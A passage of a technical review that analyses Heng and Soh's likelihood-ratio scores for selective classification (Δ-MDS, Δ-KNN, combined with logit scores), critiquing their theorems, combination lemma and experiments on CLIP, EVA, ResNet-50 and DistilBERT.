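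1. Run the classifier on every labelled training example and store the feature vector.
2. Put the vectors of right answers in one set and those of wrong answers in another, ignoring their classes.
3. For a new input, find the distances $u_1,\dots,u_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours among the right answers, and $v_1,\dots,v_k$ among the wrong ones.
4. Compute the score

$$s(x) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \log v_i - \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\log u_i.$$

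Averaging makes the score less dependent on a single distance. It should not change the ranking when there are very many examples, because the ball is then so small that the density inside it is nearly constant. The average log-distance is then lower than $\log u_k$ by about $1/d$. The same offset applies to the wrong answers, so it cancels. On CLIP, an image classifier described below, averaging lowered the mean AURC from 0.0603 to 0.0589.

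By Theorem 3, Δ-KNN becomes optimal as the number of examples grows. The two densities can have any shape as long as they are continuous and stay above some positive number. The number of neighbours $k$ must also grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers. Heng and Soh used $k=25$.

Real feature spaces are far from this limit. Some image networks have 1,024 features. If the 25th nearest wrong prediction is 20% further away than the 25th nearest right one, and the two sets are equally large, the formula gives a density ratio of $1.2^{1024}$, or about $10^{81}$. This is not a realistic estimate of the ratio, but the ranking may still be useful.

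Jiang, Kim and colleagues used the same density estimate to find the dense region of each class, and their error bound contains the term $n^{-1/(2D)}$ for $n$ examples in $D$ dimensions. Halving this term requires $4^D$ times as many examples. They also proved that if the data lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, the dimension of that surface replaces $D$ in the bound. Δ-KNN probably relies on the data having some such structure.

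### Errors on the training data

Both scores need enough wrong predictions to estimate $p_w$, and an accurate classifier makes few. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network made 69 errors on 1,000 held-out images, so Δ-MDS would have to estimate class means for 512 features from about seven errors per class.

Using the training data provides more examples but introduces a bias, because a supervised classifier is trained to get these examples right. It usually makes fewer errors on them than on new inputs, and those errors may be of a different kind, with a larger share of mislabelled or very unusual pictures. Labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on would avoid this problem, but they would have to be collected.

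### When the test inputs shift

A more serious gap affects shifted inputs, which Heng and Soh care about most. Their proofs define $p_c$ and $p_w$ as densities of test inputs, but their scores estimate both from unshifted training data. If the classifier was trained on photographs and now receives paintings, Theorems 2 and 3 guarantee nothing about the paintings.

The shift would preserve the ranking if it left the chance of a right answer unchanged at every feature vector. The likelihood ratio is the odds of a right answer times a constant, so both densities would change but the order of their ratios would not. This is a strong condition, because accuracy can differ between paintings and photographs with the same features. Suppose the classifier gets 90% of photographs and 60% of paintings right at one point in feature space, and 80% of photographs and 75% of paintings right at another.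 The training data rank the first point higher. If half of the test inputs at each point are paintings, accuracy is 75% at the first point and 77.5% at the second, so the second should rank higher.

Shifted inputs may also lie far from all the training data, where the scores extrapolate. An input far from both the right and the wrong predictions is almost equally far from each set, so Δ-KNN tends towards zero, the score for even odds. As the input moves away, Δ-MDS falls without limit if the wrong predictions are more spread out than the right ones in that direction, and rises without limit if they are less spread out. When it rises, the selector accepts pictures unlike any in the training data ahead of familiar ones.

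*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) analyses the general problem of learning from a source distribution that differs from the target. When the learner relies on source data, the bound on its target error includes a function that converts source error into target error. A rule that is nearly optimal on the source can therefore be relied on for the target only if the two distributions are closely related.

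### The experiments

The two scores have no guarantee for shifted inputs, so the case for them rests on experiments. Heng and Soh tested three image classifiers: CLIP, EVA and ResNet-50. The version of CLIP they used, from a project called Data Filtering Networks, learned from captioned images and classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class. EVA is a large network with supervised training, and ResNet-50 is a smaller one trained only on ImageNet. EVA correctly classifies 84.3% of ordinary ImageNet images, and CLIP 80.4%.

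The shifted images came from ImageNet-R, the set of renditions mentioned earlier, and five other variants of ImageNet:

- ImageNet-Sketch has drawings.
- ImageNet-C has images with blur, noise, weather effects and digital distortions, used here at the highest severity.
- ImageNet-A has natural photographs that mislead classifiers.
- ObjectNet has everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.
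- ImageNetV2 is a newer test set built in the same way as the original.

Heng and Soh mixed each variant with ordinary ImageNet images to imitate a deployed system that receives both. Part of every test set therefore matched the data used to estimate the densities. They tested EVA and ResNet-50 only on the variants that cover all 1,000 classes, which excluded ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. For text, they trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify Amazon reviews and tested it on ordinary and shifted reviews.

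The table shows the NAURC of each score used alone (lower is better). The image columns are averages over the test sets, including ordinary ImageNet.

| Score | CLIP, 7 test sets | EVA, 4 test sets | ResNet-50, 4 test sets | DistilBERT, shifted reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.226 | 0.401 |
| RLog | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.410 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.569 | 0.284 | 0.977 | 0.750 |
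| Δ-MDS | 0.276 | 0.180 | 0.380 | 0.422 |
| KNN | 0.474 | 0.282 | 0.940 | 0.711 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.521 | 0.412 |

Modelling the wrong answers improved both distance scores for all four classifiers. On CLIP, it roughly halved the NAURC. The AURC (×100) fell by about 40%, from 11.3 to 6.50 for Mahalanobis and from 9.83 to 5.89 for nearest neighbours.

The CLIP results support the conclusion that the location of the errors carries useful information, but not Heng and Soh's stronger reading that the assumptions of their theory hold well in practice. The difference shows in ResNet-50, whose plain distance scores were close to random. The new versions improved on them greatly, but both still ranked inputs much worse than MSP.

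RLog, which needs no training examples, had a lower average than either new score on all three image classifiers. Its AURC on CLIP was 5.67, on the same scale. MSP was best on the reviews. The new scores are more useful when combined with a logit score, since adding RLog to them gave lower averages than RLog alone on all three image classifiers.

The results show no clear pattern of the new scores losing most on images that look least like ordinary photographs. We would expect such a pattern if the missing guarantee were the main weakness. On CLIP, Δ-KNN beat RLog on ordinary ImageNet images, ImageNetV2 and the distorted images of ImageNet-C, but lost on the other four test sets, which include the renditions and sketches. On EVA, Δ-MDS lost to RLog on ordinary images but beat it on sketches, with an AURC of 5.76 against 5.90.

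The new scores also did well under semantic shift, although their models of wrong answers were built without examples of unknown classes. Heng and Soh mixed ImageNet with four datasets of unfamiliar objects, species and scenes. On EVA, the average AURC was 5.70 for Δ-MDS, 6.60 for plain Mahalanobis and 6.80 for RLog. On CLIP, it was 9.09 for Δ-KNN, 13.1 for plain nearest neighbours and 9.73 for RLog. Plain distance to the training data beat RLog only on EVA, but adding a model of wrong answers improved the distance score on both.

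On CIFAR-10, Gogulapati tested a distance score that does not model the errors. It measured the distance to the average correct prediction in the predicted class, and its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions was 0.822, compared with 0.923 for MSP. The test used one network, one training run and no shifted images, and the distance ignored correlations between features, so the result is weak evidence of how Δ-MDS or Δ-KNN would have performed on the same data.

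### How many labelled examples the scores need

Heng and Soh also varied the share of ImageNet's labelled training images used to build the scores for CLIP. They reported this experiment only for sums with RLog, which alone has an AURC of 4.83 on ordinary ImageNet images.

| Share of labelled images | Δ-MDS plus RLog | Δ-KNN plus RLog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | not applicable | 4.81 |
| 1% | 10.5 | 4.58 |
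| 10% | 4.19 | 4.17 |
| 50% | 4.14 | 3.98 |
| 100% | 4.13 | 3.98 |

With 0.1% of the images, or about one per class, there are too few to compute the class means for Δ-MDS. With 1%, there are roughly ten per class, and CLIP probably gets about two of them wrong. Adding Δ-MDS to RLog then more than doubles the AURC, so an engineer with this little data would do better to use RLog alone. With 10%, adding Δ-MDS already gives most of its benefit.

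Heng and Soh describe Δ-KNN as especially robust to a lack of labels, but their experiment shows only that adding a poorly estimated Δ-KNN to RLog did no harm. It doesn't show that Δ-KNN ranks inputs well alone. At 0.1%, the sum barely improves on RLog, which suggests that RLog accounts for nearly all of the sum's performance.

### Which networks have Gaussian features

Δ-MDS did better than Δ-KNN on EVA and ResNet-50, and worse on CLIP. Heng and Soh attribute this to how the models were trained. If each class has Gaussian features with a shared covariance matrix, the quadratic term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is the same for every class and cancels when comparing classes. The probability of each class is then a softmax of linear functions of $z$, which is the form of a supervised network's last layer. CLIP is trained contrastively, which pulls matching images and captions together and pushes others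 apart. Heng and Soh argue that its features do not satisfy the Gaussian assumption, so Δ-KNN, which does not make that assumption, suits CLIP better.

Gaussian classes lead to a softmax of linear functions, but a network with a softmax layer need not have Gaussian features. Müller and Hein found that many supervised networks do not. In two image networks, SwinV2 and DeiT3, the features had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, and their spread differed between classes. In a third network, trained with a different recipe, the features were roughly Gaussian and had a similar spread in each class.

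Dividing each feature vector by its length brought the features of SwinV2 and DeiT3 closer to the assumptions. Across the 44 classifiers, it reduced the average share of shifted images that the Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%. Müller and Hein did not separate right from wrong answers, but the same change would be easy to try with Δ-MDS.

Contrastive features may also be more Gaussian than Heng and Soh assume. In *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution*, Betser, Gofer and colleagues (2026) proved that, under certain assumptions, a standard contrastive objective pushes low-dimensional projections of the features towards a Gaussian as the number of features grows. They also trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with contrastive and supervised objectives, and found that the features were nearly Gaussian after contrastive training but deviated substantially after supervised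 training. This does not refute Heng and Soh's explanation, because it concerns the distribution of features across all inputs together, while Δ-MDS needs Gaussian features within each class, separately for right and wrong answers.

The results on the reviews do not fit the explanation either. DistilBERT was trained with a softmax objective, like EVA, but Δ-KNN did slightly better than Δ-MDS on it. The experiments cover only four classifiers, which also differ in size, data and accuracy, so they cannot show that the type of training determines which score works better.

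## Adding log-likelihood ratios: the combination lemma and its premises

On all three image classifiers, RLog plus Δ-MDS or Δ-KNN had a lower average AURC than RLog alone. Heng and Soh expected this because the scores draw on different things. Logit scores use the class boundaries that the classifier has learned, and distance scores use the positions of training examples in feature space, so each might make up for the other's mistakes. Their combined score is

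$$t(x) = s_1(x) + \lambda\, s_2(x),$$

where the combination weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second score counts. They support it with a lemma that has a two-line proof. The lemma needs more premises than its wording suggests, and the sums work in practice for a different reason from the one it gives.

### The lemma and its proof

Lemma 2 of Heng and Soh concerns two Neyman–Pearson optimal scores, each with its own pair of densities. The score $s_1$ is a monotonic function of the ratio $L_1 = p_c^{(1)}/p_w^{(1)}$, and $s_2$ is a monotonic function of $L_2 = p_c^{(2)}/p_w^{(2)}$. The lemma is that, for any real $\lambda$, the sum $t$ is a monotonic function of $L_1 L_2^{\lambda}$.

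For the proof, they replace each score with the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, since this does not change how the score ranks inputs. Then

$$t = \log L_1 + \lambda \log L_2 = \log\left(L_1 L_2^{\lambda}\right) = \log\frac{p_c^{(1)}\,\bigl(p_c^{(2)}\bigr)^{\lambda}}{p_w^{(1)}\,\bigl(p_w^{(2)}\bigr)^{\lambda}}.$$

This identifies the ranking that the sum produces, but not whether that ranking is any good. The best ranking is by the true ratio $p_c/p_w$. To connect the two, Heng and Soh assume that the true densities have the same product form, which they call tilted:

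$$p_c = \frac{p_c^{(1)}\,\bigl(p_c^{(2)}\bigr)^{\lambda}}{Z_c}, \qquad p_w = \frac{p_w^{(1)}\,\bigl(p_w^{(2)}\bigr)^{\lambda}}{Z_w}.$$

The constants $Z_c$ and $Z_w$ make each density integrate to 1. The true ratio is then $L_1 L_2^{\lambda}$ times the constant $Z_w/Z_c$, so the sum is optimal.

This assumption is sufficient but stronger than necessary. The exact condition is that $p_c/p_w$ is a strictly increasing function of $L_1 L_2^{\lambda}$. For example, some kinds of picture may be common among right and wrong answers alike, which would give both true densities an extra factor $h(x)$ that cancels in the ratio. The true ratio could also be the square root of $L_1 L_2^{\lambda}$, if both scores exaggerated the evidence to the same degree.

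The lemma allows any $\lambda$, but the condition does not. Suppose a portrait has log-ratios of 2 and 0, and a drawing has 0 and 1. The portrait ranks first when $\lambda = 1$ (2 to 1), but the drawing ranks first when $\lambda = 3$ (3 to 2), and at most one of these orders can be right. With a negative weight, the tilted densities may not exist. For example, if $p_c^{(1)}$ and $p_c^{(2)}$ are both $N(0,1)$ and $\lambda = -1$, the product $p_c^{(1)} \bigl(p_c^{(2)}\bigr)^{-1}$ is constant along the whole line, so no $Z_c$ makes it integrate to 1.

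### The scale of each score

The proof is weakest where it replaces each score with a logarithm. Applying an increasing function to a score is harmless when the selector uses that score alone, but it can change the ranking when the selector adds scores together.

Suppose the true likelihood ratio is $L_1 L_2$, so the sum of the two logarithms with $\lambda = 1$ is optimal. An engineer uses $\log L_1$ for one score but $L_2$ itself for the other. Each score is still Neyman–Pearson optimal for its own pair of densities.

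| Input | $\log L_1$ | $\log L_2$ | $\log L_1 + \log L_2$ | $L_2$ | $\log L_1 + L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| C | 1.1 | 2 | 3.1 | 7.39 | 8.49 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 20.09 | 20.09 |

The correct order is C, D, A, B, but the engineer's sum puts D ahead of C, and no weight gives the correct order. Ranking A above B requires $2.72\lambda > 0.9 + \lambda$, which means $\lambda > 0.524$. Ranking C above D requires $1.1 + 7.39\lambda > 20.09\lambda$, which means $\lambda < 0.087$. The lemma is therefore false as worded and needs the added premise that both scores are on the logarithmic scale.

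Rescaling the log-likelihood ratios by positive factors or shifting them by constants does no harm. If $s_1 = a_1\log L_1 + b_1$ and $s_2 = a_2\log L_2 + b_2$, with $a_1$ and $a_2$ positive, then $s_1 + \lambda s_2$ ranks inputs by $L_1 L_2^{\lambda a_2/a_1}$, and the engineer can adjust $\lambda$ to get any desired weight.

No other smooth transformation is safe when the two log-ratios can vary independently. Write $u = \log L_1$ and $v = \log L_2$, and suppose the correct ranking is by $u + \lambda v$, with $\lambda$ not zero. If the engineer adds $f(u)$ and $\mu\, g(v)$ instead, the ranking stays correct only if

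$$f(u) + \mu\, g(v) = F(u + \lambda v)$$

for some increasing function $F$. Differentiating by $u$ gives $f'(u) = F'(u+\lambda v)$, and differentiating by $v$ gives $\mu\, g'(v) = \lambda F'(u+\lambda v)$. Therefore $\mu\, g'(v) = \lambda f'(u)$ for every $u$ and $v$. One side depends only on $v$ and the other only on $u$, so both are constant, and $f$ and $g$ are straight lines.

Three of the scores meet this requirement if their own assumptions hold. Up to an additive constant, Δ-MDS is then twice the log-likelihood ratio, Δ-KNN is the log-likelihood ratio divided by $d$, the number of features, and RLog is approximately the log-likelihood ratio.

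MSP does not meet this condition. When the log-odds of a right answer are 0, 4 and 8, a perfectly calibrated MSP is 0.5, 0.982 and 0.9997. Both steps add the same amount of evidence, but the first raises MSP by 0.482 and the second by only 0.018. When MSP is added to another score, it therefore barely separates confident answers, and the other score determines their order. Adding $\log\bigl(\text{MSP}/(1-\text{MSP})\bigr)$ instead of MSP avoids this problem.

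### When both scores are already optimal

The lemma gives each score its own pair of densities, but a classifier on a given mix of inputs has only one $p_c$ and one $p_w$. Suppose both scores are optimal for this pair. Then $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the same ratio $\Lambda$, and on the logarithmic scale

$$t = (1+\lambda)\log\Lambda.$$

With a positive weight $\lambda$, the sum ranks inputs as each score does alone, so adding the scores doesn't improve the ranking. This holds on any scale because the sum of two increasing functions of $\Lambda$ is also increasing. If $\lambda = -1$, all inputs tie, and if $\lambda < -1$, the ranking reverses.

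If a sum ranks inputs better than one of its parts, that part was not optimal, so the improvement is evidence against the lemma's premise. On CLIP, Δ-KNN plus RLog had a lower AURC than either part on all seven test sets. Unless these differences are due to chance, neither part was optimal on any of the seven.

In these experiments, the logits contain no evidence that the features lack. EVA computes its logits from the output of its penultimate layer, which the distance scores also use. CLIP's logits are dot products between its image features and fixed embeddings of the class descriptions. Given the exact likelihood ratio of the features, adding a logit score could not improve the ranking, so the gain must come from errors in the estimates of that ratio. More evidence can lower a selector's risk, but the lemma can't be defended on that basis here by saying that RLog is optimal for the logits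 and Δ-KNN for the features.

To see how, write the scores as $s_1 = \log\Lambda + e_1$ and $s_2 = \log\Lambda + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are errors that vary from input to input. Dividing the sum by $1+\lambda$, which does not affect the ranking for a positive weight, gives

$$\frac{t}{1+\lambda} = \log\Lambda + \frac{e_1 + \lambda e_2}{1+\lambda}.$$

The sum replaces the two scores' errors with their weighted average. Suppose the true log-ratio is 2 for a photograph and 1 for a sketch. RLog is exact on the photograph but overrates the sketch by 1.5, so it wrongly ranks the sketch higher, at 2.5 to 2. If Δ-KNN is also exact on the photograph but underrates the sketch by 0.5, the sum is 4 for the photograph and 3 for the sketch, which is the right order. If Δ-KNN instead overrates the sketch by 1.5 as well, the sum is 4 for the photograph and 5 for the sketch, which is still the wrong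 order. The benefit of adding the scores depends on whether they err on different inputs, so the best weight depends on how their errors correlate.

### Opinion pools and products of experts

The tilted product is an old formula in statistics. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed ways for a group of experts to merge their probability distributions into one. One of these ways is the logarithmic opinion pool, which takes a weighted average of the experts' log-densities. For experts with densities $f_1,\dots,f_n$, the pool is

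$$\frac{\prod_i f_i^{\,w_i}}{\int \prod_i f_i^{\,w_i}}, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, gave a reason to prefer this formula. Suppose the experts disagree about some quantity, then all see the same new data and agree on how likely the data are for each value of the quantity. They could update their own distributions and then pool them, or pool first and update the result. Genest proved that, under some regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only formula for which the order makes no difference. The logarithmic pool has this property because updating multiplies every expert's density by the same likelihood $\ell$. This multiplies the pool by $\ell^{\,w_1+\dots+w_n}$, which equals $\ell$ since the weights add up to 1. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally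 Bayesian Pooling Operators*, characterised every pooling formula with this property.

The weights in Lemma 2, 1 and $\lambda$, sum to more than 1 when $\lambda$ is positive, so evidence that both scores share counts $1+\lambda$ times. Whether this is a mistake depends on what information the scores rely on. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue for geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, when the experts rely on shared information, and for multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them when each expert relies on private information.

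If two scores each give an answer an 80% chance of being right, the geometric pool with equal weights also gives 80%. Multiplying the probabilities and renormalizing gives $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or 94%. A selector that requires 90% would accept the answer only if it multiplied. But the odds from multiplying are the square of the odds from the geometric pool, so both methods rank all inputs in the same order. An engineer who sets the threshold on labelled examples can therefore use either method. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking.

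Genest's theorem concerns the consistency of a group's opinions. It does not imply that the pooled distribution is close to the truth, which a selector needs. In *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, Genest and Schervish (1985) derived a more relevant result, a product formula for a decision maker who regards the experts' judgments of an event as independent, both when the event occurs and when it does not. Here the event is that the answer is right, and an engineer can check on labelled examples whether the scores are independent among right answers and among wrong ones.

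Machine learning uses a version of this formula. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) multiplies the densities of several simple models, called experts, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. The product can fit the data well even if every expert assigns substantial probability to inputs that never occur, provided that those inputs differ between experts.

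Suppose that among the pictures a classifier gets right, 90% are sharp, 90% are taken by day, and the two properties are independent. One expert knows only about sharpness and the other only about daylight.

| Kind of picture | Sharpness expert | Daylight expert | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, day | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Sharp, night | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Blurred, day | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
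| Blurred, night | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The product is exactly $p_c$. If $p_w$ is also a product of this kind, the true likelihood ratio is $L_1 L_2$, and adding the two log-ratios with $\lambda = 1$ is optimal. For example, if 50% of the wrong answers are on sharp pictures and 60% are on daytime pictures, again independently, the sharpness ratio is 1.8 for a sharp picture and 0.2 otherwise. The daylight ratio is 1.5 for a daytime picture and 0.25 for a night one. A sharp picture taken at night has a true ratio of $0.09/0.20 = 0.45$, which equals $1.8 \times 0.25$.

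The product form can also fail completely. Suppose a wildlife park's classifier copes with colour pictures by day and grey infrared pictures by night. It struggles with grey pictures taken in daytime fog and with colour pictures taken with a flash at night.

| Kind of picture | $p_c$ | $p_w$ | $p_c/p_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, day | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Grey, night | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Grey, day | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
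| Colour, night | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are on colour pictures, so the best score that uses only colour has a likelihood ratio of 1 for every picture. The same is true of the best score that uses only the time of day. Although each score is optimal for the evidence it uses, every weighted sum of the two gives all four kinds of picture the same value. A selector that used colour and time together could separate the pictures well.

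Even when the product form is wrong, pooling limits the damage in one respect. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\bigl(P(x)/Q(x)\bigr)$, measures how far a model $Q$ is from the true distribution $P$, and is zero when they match. For models $Q_m$ and non-negative weights that add up to 1, Hinton gives the bound

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(P\,\Big\|\,\frac{\prod_m Q_m^{\,w_m}}{Z}\right) \le \sum_m w_m\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_m),$$

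where $Z$ is the sum of the unscaled product over all inputs. Substituting the pool into the definition shows that the two sides differ by exactly $\log(1/Z)$. If the models are identical, $Z = 1$ and pooling gains nothing. The more they differ, the smaller $Z$ is and the larger the gain. In the table of sharpness and daylight, each expert has a divergence of 0.37 from $p_c$, and their pool with equal weights of 1/2 has $Z = 0.8$ and a divergence of 0.14.

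The bound gives only limited support to combined scores. It compares the pool with the average model, so the pool can still be worse than the best model. It also measures how well a single density fits, but a selector has to rank inputs correctly by the ratio of two densities. Finally, Hinton trains the experts together so that their product fits the data. Heng and Soh compute each score separately and then add them, so nothing in their procedure pushes the product towards the true $p_c$ or $p_w$.

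### Results of adding a logit score to a distance score

The evidence for the sums is therefore experimental. The table below gives Heng and Soh's average AURC (×100, lower is better) for each sum and its parts on the test sets described in the previous section.

| Classifier | Logit score alone | Distance score alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | RLog, 5.67 | Δ-KNN, 5.89 | 5.01 |
| CLIP | RLog, 5.67 | Δ-MDS, 6.50 | 5.12 |
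| EVA | RLog, 4.11 | Δ-MDS, 4.18 | 3.86 |
| EVA | RLog, 4.11 | Δ-KNN, 4.31 | 4.00 |
| ResNet-50 | RLog, 16.2 | Δ-MDS, 21.1 | 15.8 |
| ResNet-50 | RLog, 16.2 | Δ-KNN, 25.3 | 16.0 |
| DistilBERT, shifted reviews | MSP, 13.9 | Δ-MDS, 14.4 | 13.6 |
| DistilBERT, shifted reviews | MSP, 13.9 | Δ-KNN, 14.2 | 13.8 |
| DistilBERT, shifted reviews | RLog, 14.1 | Δ-MDS, 14.4 | 13.9 |
| DistilBERT, shifted reviews | RLog, 14.1 | Δ-KNN, 14.2 | 13.8 |

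Every sum has a lower average than either of its parts. The best sum improves on the best single score by about 12% on CLIP, 6% on EVA and 2% on both ResNet-50 and the shifted reviews. On ordinary reviews, the best sum is again Δ-MDS plus MSP, at 11.9 against 12.2 for MSP alone. Heng and Soh give no margins of error for these figures, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

A distance score that performs poorly alone can still improve a sum. On ResNet-50, Δ-MDS is far worse than RLog, yet adding it to RLog lowers the average a little. This fits the averaged-errors explanation, since a score that is often wrong can still be right on inputs where RLog is wrong.

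A sum sometimes did worse than a single score, which the averages don't show. On CLIP, adding Δ-MDS to RLog worsened the AURC on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, from 0.81 to 1.09. Δ-KNN plus RLog did not have this problem. On ResNet-50, MSP alone did better on sketches than either sum, with 23.4 against 24.1 and 24.3.

If the gains come from averaging different errors, combining two scores of the same type should help less than combining a logit score with a distance score. Heng and Soh tested this on CLIP.

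| Sum | AURC of each part | AURC of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Δ-KNN and RLog | 5.89 and 5.67 | 5.01 |
| Δ-KNN and MSP | 5.89 and 8.43 | 5.62 |
| MSP and RLog | 8.43 and 5.67 | 5.61 |
| Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN | 6.50 and 5.89 | 6.16 |

Combining the two logit scores barely improves on RLog, and combining the two distance scores does worse than Δ-KNN alone. Both distance scores use the same features and labelled examples, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. The worse result is also due to the choice of weight, because giving Δ-MDS a weight of zero would have left Δ-KNN's 5.89 unchanged.

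The table also seems to support the premise about scale, since Δ-KNN gained more from being combined with RLog, which is roughly on the logarithmic scale, than with MSP, which is not. But RLog is also a much better score than MSP on CLIP, which could explain the larger gain. A cleaner test would add Δ-KNN to MSP and to MSP's log-odds, then compare the two sums.

On the reviews, MSP worked at least as well as RLog in the sums despite being on the wrong scale, possibly because the task is hard. The AURC and NAURC figures together imply that DistilBERT is wrong on about 28% of the shifted reviews. MSP is nearly linear in the log-odds when the classifier is unsure and flattens only when the classifier is confident, so the scale may matter less here.

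Heng and Soh suggest that the best sum often pairs the best distance score with the best logit score. This holds on CLIP and EVA. On the reviews, Δ-KNN is the better distance score alone, but Δ-MDS gives the better sum with MSP. How well a score performs alone is an imperfect guide to how well it combines, because a somewhat worse score's mistakes may overlap less with those of the other score.

Under semantic shift, adding RLog improved the average AURC of Δ-KNN on CLIP from 9.09 to 8.31, but slightly worsened that of Δ-MDS on EVA, from 5.70 to 5.75. On EVA, RLog alone was slightly better than Δ-MDS under covariate shift but clearly worse on unknown classes, so a weight on RLog that suits covariate shift may be too high for unknown classes.

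Heng and Soh also use the AURC to choose between classifiers. They recommend EVA because its best sum has an AURC of 3.86, compared with 5.01 for CLIP. But EVA's figure is an average over the four test sets that cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while CLIP's also includes three sets with fewer classes. On the same four sets, CLIP's best sum has an AURC of 6.43, so their recommendation still holds and EVA's lead is larger than they state. The mismatch matters more for NAURC, which adjusts for accuracy. They call EVA's 0.157 and CLIP's 0.163 similar, but CLIP has 0.187 on the same four sets. EVA therefore benefits from a better ranking as well as higher accuracy.

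### How Heng and Soh chose the weight

Lemma 2 does not determine $\lambda$. Heng and Soh choose it so that the two terms in the sum have similar magnitudes. They multiply only the logit score by $\lambda$, so the weights differ enormously.

| Classifier | $\lambda$ in Δ-MDS + $\lambda$ RLog | $\lambda$ in Δ-KNN + $\lambda$ RLog |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 10,000 | 10 |
| EVA | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| DistilBERT | 1,000 | 0.05 |

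With MSP in place of RLog on DistilBERT, the weights were 1,000 for Δ-MDS and 0.5 for Δ-KNN.

These values show how far the scores are from true log-likelihood ratios. If every assumption held, Δ-MDS would be twice the log-likelihood ratio and RLog would equal it, apart from constants. Weighting both ratios equally would then require $\lambda = 2$, not 1,000 or 10,000. With Δ-KNN, equal weighting would require $\lambda = 1/d$, or about 0.001 for a network with 1,024 features. The weights in the table are at least 50 times as large.

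Hinton notes that giving an expert a weight of 100 is equivalent to using 100 copies of it. If the sum for CLIP is read as a product of densities in this way, it contains 5,000 copies of RLog's ratio for each copy of Δ-MDS's. It is implausible that RLog carries 5,000 times as much evidence. Part of the factor may come from the scale of the logits, since RLog can equal the log-likelihood ratio only at the right temperature. Much of the rest probably comes from the distance scores, which exaggerate the evidence in high dimensions, where small differences in distance can imply a density ratio of $10^{81}$. A large $\lambda$ keeps such a score from dominating RLog.

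Balancing magnitudes is a crude way to correct the exaggeration, because only differences in score between inputs affect a ranking. Suppose a distance score runs from 500 to 510 and a logit score from 0 to 5. Their midpoints are 505 and 2.5, so balancing them gives $\lambda = 202$. The logit term then varies by 1,010 and the distance term by only 10, so the distance score has almost no influence. Matching the ranges instead gives $\lambda = 2$.

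This can happen with Δ-MDS, which includes a constant that depends on the two covariance matrices. If the variance of the features were 1.2 times as large for wrong answers as for right ones in each of 1,024 dimensions, the constant would be about −187. It would change the magnitude of every score but not the order of the inputs. An engineer can avoid the problem by subtracting each score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before adding the scores. That still gives a poor score as much influence as a good one, which would be questionable for ResNet-50, where Δ-MDS is much worse than RLog.

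A rough weight may be good enough when the two scores are about equally good. Heng and Soh varied $\lambda$ for Δ-KNN plus RLog with CLIP on ordinary ImageNet images and found that the results were not very sensitive to it. Even extreme weights do limited harm in that case, since a weight of zero leaves Δ-KNN, with an AURC of 4.60, and a very large weight leaves RLog, with 4.83, compared with 3.98 for the weight they used. On ResNet-50, a weight near zero would leave Δ-MDS, whose average AURC is about 30% higher than RLog's, so a badly chosen $\lambda$ could raise the AURC by far more than combining the scores lowers it.

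## Weights for independent and for correlated scores

The best weight for combining two scores depends on how well each one separates right answers from wrong ones and how much they overlap in what they measure. Balancing the scores' magnitudes accounts for neither, but an engineer can estimate both from labelled examples.

Let $s(x) = (s_1(x), \dots, s_m(x))$ be the list of scores for an input, and let $f_c$ and $f_w$ be the densities of this list among right and wrong answers. The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to any kind of observation, including a list of scores. Among all selectors that use only these $m$ scores, the best one ranks inputs by the joint likelihood ratio

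$$L(s) = \frac{f_c(s)}{f_w(s)}.$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that the joint ratio is never worse than a single score or any weighted sum of the scores, at any coverage. Heng and Soh's combination lemma requires each score to be optimal for its own pair of densities, but using the joint ratio places no conditions on the individual scores.

The joint ratio can still be worse than the ratio $p_c/p_w$ of the full inputs. $L(s)$ equals the average of $p_c/p_w$ over the wrong answers with scores $s$, so inputs with identical scores get the same value even if their $p_c/p_w$ differs. The joint ratio matches the full-input ratio only if the scores are sufficient, meaning that inputs with the same scores always have the same $p_c/p_w$. For example, if a sharp and a blurred picture have identical logits, no combination of logit scores can separate them, but adding a distance score might.

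The list should contain the scores themselves, not their individual likelihood ratios. In the earlier example, colour and time of day are informative only together, so replacing each with its separate ratio would erase all the evidence.

The problem of combining scores is therefore solved in principle, but applying the solution requires estimating $f_c$ and $f_w$, which is far easier for two or three scores than for 1,024 features.

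### Independent scores

Suppose the scores are independent among right answers and also among wrong answers. Both joint densities are then products, and

$$\log L(s) = \sum_{i=1}^m \log\frac{f_c(s_i)}{f_w(s_i)}.$$

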